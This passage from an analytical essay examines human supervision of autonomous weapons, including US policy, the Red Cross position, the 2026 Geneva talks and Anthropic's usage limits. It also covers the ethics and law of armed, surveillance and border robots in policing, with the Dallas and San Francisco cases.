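Another case shows that a human supervisor can deserve part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. That left one person to watch a machine that rarely needed help, a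 tedious job that people do badly.

An army could do the same by posting a soldier beside the switch of a sentry gun that fires faster than anyone can react. After a wrongful death, an inquiry might find that the soldier was on duty, had the power to stop the gun, and didn't use it. *Warfare* raises a similar worry about whoever activates a weapon that then behaves unpredictably.

Supervisors may also feel too little responsibility before the machine acts. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a "moral buffer" that weakens people's sense of responsibility when a machine takes part in a decision. An officer who thinks the software is making the decision may check it less carefully, and may still have to answer for it in court.

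Adding a supervisor can therefore appear to close the responsibility gap while only moving the blame to someone who doesn't deserve it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition gives a better test. If the soldier at the switch doesn't understand the gun or can't affect what it does, investigators should look for someone who understood it and could affect what it did, probably the officer who designed the post. If there is no such person, the gun was not under meaningful human control, and the army should not have switched it on.

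### How to tell whether a supervisor is deciding

An army can measure whether its supervisors exercise judgement. Airports already test screeners by occasionally adding an image of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and recording whether the screener notices. An army could similarly include 50 suggestions it knows to be wrong in every 1,000, and remove them before anyone attacks. Officers who catch 40 of the 50 are exercising judgement, but officers who catch only three are approving almost anything they are shown, even if regulations call them supervisors.

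The test should also count the correct suggestions that officers reject, since an officer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. The results could help set how many targets an officer may review in an hour. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and an officer who notices when two names have been confused may still miss an error caused by an out-of-date map.

Supervisors also need to be able to refuse without damaging their careers. The Predator pilot could refuse because the ground commander who asked for the strike couldn't make the drone fire. An officer whose superiors demand a certain number of targets each day has much less freedom to refuse, even with plenty of time to decide.

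Even excellent supervision doesn't answer every objection. An officer who can only accept or reject what a machine proposes never sees the people it overlooked, such as a wounded soldier it failed to report near the target. Supervision also does little about leaders who use force too readily. But it can satisfy someone who thinks a person should consider each killing, though only if the supervisor actually does this rather than just checking that the target is a man.

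### Where governments, the Red Cross and a company draw the line

The United States does not require a person to approve each attack. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of Defense's summary. The phrase has lacked a clear definition (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that judgement can mean involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not mean manual control of it.

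Horowitz, who by then worked at the Pentagon and helped revise the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It requires realistic testing and compliance with the law of war, and it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Breaking Defense also reports that these reviews can be waived when the military need is urgent.

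In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's text doesn't support this if "in the loop" means approving each attack, because it expressly covers autonomous weapons, which by definition need no such approval. The official added that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That is correct as far as it goes, but it creates a moral crumple zone if the operator had no real chance to intervene.

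On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the policy to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that links sensors, analysts and weapons, not only the weapon. That broader definition would fit cases like Lavender, where the important choice came before any weapon was involved. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a fast rewrite would reduce testing or human judgement, and wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would prevent this (Gallego, 2026).

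A draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June is more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, provide adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. These requirements are useful, but they mostly concern the machine, so a weapon could meet them even if its operator had only 20 seconds to assess each target.

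Rules also need people to enforce them. Congress's auditors found that military AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo has set deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

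Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, where no civilians are present, with limits on place, duration and scale, and with a person able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time. These conditions could permit a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, but not the Bakhmut drones as their maker describes them.

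The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons mainly because their effects are indiscriminate, an objection that could lapse if the weapons improved. It wants to ban the autonomous targeting of people partly because of the law that protects civilians and wounded soldiers, but also out of an ethical concern for humanity that better software wouldn't remove. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during November's conference, urged governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

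At the Geneva conference of November 2026, the 128 member states gave their expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, but set no limits themselves. The New Indian Express reports that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Jurist, it is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, but the conference needed consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

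Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The company's stated reasons were narrower than the stand against killer robots that people often describe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians, and that the necessary safeguards don't yet exist. He called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracies, said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, and offered to help make them more reliable.

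According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon decided in January that AI suppliers must accept any lawful use of their models, and it acted against Anthropic after the company refused. Anthropic's limit on "fully autonomous" weapons also wouldn't cover most of what happened with Lavender. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped the US military orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have worked in parallel, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. But a company that lets its software suggest targets depends on the military's supervisors to make real decisions. The limit also depends on what "fully autonomous" means, and Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on that.

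| Position | What it requires | Main moral ground | If the machine performed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 version | "Appropriate" human judgement, tests and reviews | Lawful, reliable use under human responsibility | No ban to lift; human judgement still required |
| Red Cross | No autonomous attacks on people, no unpredictable weapons, strict limits on the rest | Protection of civilians and concern for humanity | Ban on targeting people would remain |
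| Geneva conference, November 2026 | Two years of work on an instrument | None agreed | Undecided |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No use of its models in fully autonomous weapons | Unreliability and lack of safeguards | Stated reasons would mostly lapse |

The Red Cross and Anthropic would both keep today's language models out of a drone that hunts soldiers by itself. If tests showed in 2028 that such a drone made fewer mistakes than well-equipped officers, and the safeguards existed, most of Anthropic's stated reasons for refusing would no longer apply, but the Red Cross would still want a ban. Governments that want an agreement that lasts as the technology improves will therefore have to decide whether they object to all machines that choose human targets or only to those that choose badly.

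## Does the answer differ for police, border and guard robots?

The Geneva talks are about weapons for war, in which an army may lawfully kill an enemy soldier in his sleep. Police have to arrest a sleeping bank robber rather than kill him, even if he has shot three people.

### When police may kill

In war, belonging to the enemy's forces is usually enough to make someone a lawful target, but human rights law doesn't let police kill anyone for belonging to a group, such as a gang or a banned party. The main international standard for police is a set of principles on force and firearms that a United Nations congress on crime adopted in 1990. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that a killing by police must be necessary, proportionate to the threat, and a last resort to protect life. Officers should also give a clear warning before they shoot, unless this would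 endanger someone or be pointless.

| | War | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be killed | Enemy fighters, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight | Someone who poses an imminent threat to life, if nothing milder would stop them |
| Arrest or capture | Usually optional | Comes first |
| Whose injuries count in judging proportionality | Civilians' | Everyone's, including the suspect's |
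| Can a death be the aim? | Yes | No, the aim is to stop the threat |

This makes the task much harder for software. A military drone can start by recognising a kind of target, such as a tank or a uniformed soldier, but police have no equivalent kind of person to look for. Even if a robot correctly recognises that a man is holding a gun, that doesn't justify shooting him, because he may be a hunter or an off-duty officer. The robot would also have to predict what he will do in the next few seconds, and whether a shout or a closed door would stop him.

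### A robot has no life to defend

Police who kill someone usually say they were defending themselves. But someone who stabs a robot only damages police equipment, and Peter Asaro points out in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* that "a robot has no right to self-defense".

Arkin expected robots to hold fire in war because they need not protect themselves. In policing, the same fact also removes the most common justification for firing. Suppose a man with a knife is alone in a kitchen and attacks whoever comes in. An officer who enters may have to shoot him in self-defense. If the police send a robot instead, his attack on it gives no one a reason to kill him.

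Police may also use force to defend other people, and that justification still applies if the man has a hostage or if an officer is standing beside the robot. Whether a robot's use of force is justified therefore depends partly on where the police put their own people, and sending an officer in with an armed robot would recreate the danger the robot was meant to remove.

None of this depends on autonomy, because an officer who steers the robot from the street is also out of danger. But it weakens the argument from speed. If nobody in the kitchen is in danger, a person can safely take the time to decide what the robot should do.

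Guard robots raise the same problem when thieves try to steal them. In *I, Spy Robot*, Lin and Ford consider giving robots ways to avoid capture, such as repellent spray, Tasers or running away. They warn that Tasers sometimes kill people, and that a fleeing robot might run down a child. A company that armed a warehouse robot against theft would risk a thief's life to save a machine. The company would do better to let the thief take the robot and then report the theft.

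### Asaro's case against automating police force

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) asks how an engineer could design a robot to use violent force lawfully, and calls this the "deadly design problem". The robot would have to recognise threats, and a threat depends on what someone intends. A man who reaches into his pocket may be reaching for a gun or for the identity card an officer has just asked for. Almost any object can be a weapon, including a crutch. A deaf person may not respond to a shouted order, and Asaro mentions a deaf man whom police shot for this reason.

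Someone would have to decide what counts as a threat even if a robot could recognise threats perfectly. Asaro recalls the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King in 1991. Experts went through a video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of his ankle, as he lay face down, as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Software trained on those experts' opinions would learn to classify flinching as a threat.

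American designers would also have to choose between conflicting rules. According to the University of Virginia's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime*, the US constitution lets officers use deadly force on someone who might escape arrest for a serious crime. The international principles are stricter. Asaro thinks it would be irresponsible to build a robot to the weaker standard, and he asks designers to stop work on any robot that uses violent force against people.

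The claims about recognition are the most dated. Asaro thought that reading people's intentions was nearly impossible for any technology foreseeable at the time, but software has since become much better at interpreting speech and video. Still, no published test seems to show that it can tell an attack from a panic attack as reliably as a trained officer can.

The robot may also change the behaviour it is meant to predict. If it treats a man's agitation as a sign of violence and moves closer, it may frighten him into attacking. Human Rights Watch adds that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine. Officers frighten people too, though, and engineers could program a robot to back away, which is easier for a machine because it has no life to protect.

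Asaro's most lasting point is about appeals. A driver who speeds because a passenger is in labour can explain this after the fine arrives, and an official can cancel it, but nobody can cancel a shooting. This is a good reason to let machines decide on fines long before anyone considers letting them decide when to use force. It is also a reason for human officers to shoot less, so it doesn't by itself show that a machine's decision is worse than a person's.

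### Could robots make police less violent?

Welinder gives the best reply in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*. Robots could make some threats less immediate and help calm situations, so police would need deadly force less often. *Policing Police Robots* also suggests that suspects might suffer fewer injuries if robots helped with arrests and searches. In the kitchen, a robot might carry in a telephone, block the door, or keep the man busy until he tires.

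Asaro accepts part of this and suggests that a robot could grab an attacker's weapon or put itself between the attacker and the victim. The reply therefore strongly supports using unarmed robots but gives little reason to arm them.

A gunman walking through a school is a better case for arming them. Suppose he kills someone every 20 seconds, and a robot reaches him two minutes before the first officer does. If the robot can only watch, six people will die in that time. A ban on force would be hard to defend to their families. But if the robot's radio link works, an officer can look through its camera and decide within seconds. Autonomy would save lives only if the link failed and the robot couldn't knock the gunman down or pin him to a wall.

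Police may also find other uses for a robot they bought to respond to school shootings. Asaro notes that American police created SWAT teams, their heavily armed units, for bank robberies and armed riots, but now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. Duck of Minerva, a politics blog, argued after the Dallas killing described below that having robots available may lead officers to use more force. Neither point proves that armed robots would spread in the same way, but a department that wants them only for rare emergencies should have to name those emergencies in advance.

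### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, an army reservist, shot and killed five police officers in Dallas as a protest was ending, then took refuge in a college building. According to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, the standoff lasted hours, and investigators later collected 118 shell casings from the hallway between Johnson and the police negotiators. FOX 2 Detroit's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* reports that commanders agreed to strap explosives to a remotely controlled robot. Officers drove it close to Johnson and killed him by setting off about a pound of C4, the first time an American police force had used a robot this way.

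Police chief David Brown said he made the decision because negotiations had failed, according to the radio station KFYO. More than a year later, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. A legal comment that the Future of Life Institute published that month argued that liability was the same as if an officer had placed the bomb by hand, since a person controlled the robot throughout.

That seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether the killing was a last resort. Johnson was armed and had just killed five people. If officers could have stayed behind cover until he tired or ran out of ammunition, they didn't need to kill him with the robot. If he still threatened people who couldn't get away, they may have had no safer option. The public can't easily judge, because the authorities refused reporters' requests for records such as transcripts of the negotiations.

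A new state law required San Francisco's police to get approval for their equipment, so the city considered rules for such cases in advance. On 29 November 2022, its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to allow potentially lethal robots in extreme circumstances. *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that officers controlled all of the department's robots remotely and that the department had no plans to fit them with guns. A robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building or disable a violent suspect. Only three senior officers could authorise this.

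A week later, after protests, the board voted unanimously to ban lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reports that police could still send robots to inspect dangerous scenes. Police in nearby Oakland had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

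People chose the target, the moment and the amount of explosive in Dallas, and they would have done the same with San Francisco's robots. These cases are poor evidence about autonomy, but they show how distance changes a police decision. The first San Francisco policy allowed lethal force when the risk to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed "any other force option available", as Marketplace quotes it. Under that wording, police would weigh a bomb against other kinds of force, but not against withdrawing the officers and waiting, which is often the most important alternative when a robot can do the dangerous part.

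### Robots that watch and report

Most police robots are unarmed, and some of the newest have very little authority. Since 1 May 2026, 15 humanoid robots have directed traffic in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, reports that they recognise traffic violations by themselves but can't fine or detain anyone. They send a record to a police centre, where a person decides what to do. They have less decision-making authority than the speed cameras described earlier, even though they can do far more.

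A police robot can be valuable with little autonomy. Police in Łódź, Poland, have a robot dog that goes into dangerous places ahead of officers. The Greek news site Enikos reported in December 2026 that the robot sends back live pictures and relays spoken orders, and that officers control it remotely and use it only for support.

A robot's choice of whom to watch can do harm even if it never touches anyone. Lin and Ford describe the K5, a patrol robot whose sensors could collect 90 terabytes of data a year and whose software was meant to predict when a situation would become dangerous. If it follows a teenager around a shopping centre every Saturday, he may stop going there. If it sends his picture to the police, an officer may stop him in the street already expecting trouble.

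Robots also make the legal distinction between surveillance and a search less clear. In many countries, police need a judge's warrant to search a house but not to watch it from the street. Lin and Ford point out that a sensor able to detect drugs through a wall reveals what a search would, without anyone entering. A patrol robot that scanned every house it passed would in effect search the whole street. Lawmakers could require a warrant for any sensor that reveals what a search would, wherever the sensor is.

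The benefits are plausible, but *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* found little evidence for them when it reviewed American police drones in 2022. Some police forces said drones had helped them reopen roads faster after accidents or find an escaped prisoner. At least 559 municipal police departments had drones by 2020, but there were no systematic, independent evaluations.

### How fair rules can produce biased patrols

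Software can be biased because it recognises some people less well than others. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons could disproportionately harm people of colour and people with disabilities. For example, a system trained on very few images of prosthetic arms might mistake one for a weapon.

Asaro describes a subtler problem, which could arise even if a robot treated everyone it met the same way. If software sends robots where police have recorded the most crime, the robots will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to justify sending them back.

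Suppose two districts have equal numbers of offences, but old records lead the software to send 60% of patrol hours to the first. The robots record offences only where they patrol, so 60% of the new records come from that district. If the software divides the next month's hours in proportion to the records, the unfair split will stay at 60%. If it concentrates on "hot spots" by dividing the hours in proportion to the square of each district's records, the first district's share will rise to 69%, 84% and then 96% over the following three months.

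Human patrols can get into the same loop, but robots could make it worse because they can patrol all night at little cost. Police could weaken it by sending some patrols to random places and leaving the robots' own records out of the calculation. Software does have an advantage over officers on patrol, because auditors can show it thousands of pairs of scenes that differ only in someone's skin colour and count how often its response changes.

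### Whom a border or rescue robot saves

The expert who hoped that border surveillance could find people lost in the Texas desert had a good point, but rescuing people and detaining them require different alarm thresholds. Suppose software detects someone walking alone and estimates a 20% chance that the person is lost and a 20% chance that they crossed the border illegally. Sending water and a medic is sensible, even if four out of five trips turn out to be unnecessary. Handcuffing everyone with the same score would mean handcuffing four innocent people for every one who had crossed illegally.

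If every rescue also leads to an arrest, migrants may avoid the cameras by taking more dangerous routes. The system could then save some people and contribute to the deaths of others. A government that mainly wants to save lives could send the alerts to a rescue service first.

Lin and Ford ask whether a robotic boat must stop to save the crew of a sinking ship, as international rules require of other ships. They mention the argument that submarines should be exempt because surfacing gives away their position. That reason doesn't apply to a border patrol boat, which may have no room for passengers but could report the position and drop life rafts. But if its designers built it only to distinguish smugglers' boats from fishing boats, it might sail past a sinking dinghy because it had no category for people who need help.

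Rescue robots face similar choices on land. A robot that finds survivors by tracing phone signals will reach people with working phones first and young children last. Search teams without robots should therefore start where the robots are likely to miss people, such as at a nursery school.

### Machines that move from war to civilian life

Much of this equipment comes from armies, and some of it is useful elsewhere. A drone that can find infiltrators at night could help rangers track poachers across a reserve too large to patrol on foot. Before arresting anyone, the rangers would have to check that the people it found weren't villagers collecting firewood. Software that an army trained to sort people into fighters and civilians wouldn't help with that, and might lead rangers to treat anyone with a rifle as an enemy.

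Unarmed robots can also be armed with few alterations. Lin and Ford call it a short step from a surveillance drone to an armed one, since its owners may want to protect it or to strike when an unexpected chance arises. Christen and colleagues therefore ask buyers of unarmed robots to assess how likely someone is to convert them into weapons. Police in Dallas delivered a bomb with a type of robot known mainly for bomb disposal. According to Asaro, documents released in 2013 showed that the US border agency had considered fitting its unarmed Predator drones with non-lethal weapons to immobilise suspicious people.

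A planned purchase in 2026 has raised the same fear. *Trump Is Adding Terrifying Robotic Technology to His Arsenal Against Americans* (Lawrence, 2026), a post in a fiercely partisan newsletter, reports that the US immigration agency ICE plans to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot, a remotely controlled four-legged robot. Spot can carry 14 kg, and Lawrence warns that the agency could mount a gun on it. That is possible, but the planned purchase isn't evidence that ICE intends to arm the robots.

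Lin and Ford note that robot prison guards would not commit abuses like those of the human guards at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. But the robots could carry out torture efficiently if someone ordered it. Obedient machines are more dangerous inside a prison, where victims can't leave and few outsiders can see what happens.

### Rules in 2026

The University of Virginia's expert found it hard to imagine that American police could legally let a robot decide when to use force. Existing limits on deadly force apply whatever tool an officer uses. But *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) warned in June that the United States had no substantial regulation of armed police drones. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) repeated in late November that no laws protected residents from armed police robots. Both articles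 come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The expert's view and Guariglia's are compatible, because limits on when officers may kill don't stop a police department from buying an armed drone.

International law has the same gap. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets a major human rights treaty, said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons with lethal force against people at an assembly. Human Rights Watch supports this position, partly because protesters may wear masks or carry mock weapons and because the existence of such machines could frighten people into staying home. But governments in the Geneva talks have focused on armed conflict, and unless they widen the scope of the instrument they are drafting, it may not cover police.

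The Policing Project, an American group, has drafted a model rule that goes further than a ban on autonomous weapons. It would forbid police from arming robots against people, using them in ways likely to injure someone, or threatening anyone with them. The rule would have prohibited the Dallas bomb, even though people controlled it. It would also prevent police from using an armed robot against a school gunman when nothing else could reach him in time, so lawmakers who adopt it should accept that people might occasionally die as a result. Its limits on force would not stop a patrol robot from following the same teenager every Saturday. Preventing that would require separate rules on surveillance and on how police choose where to patrol.
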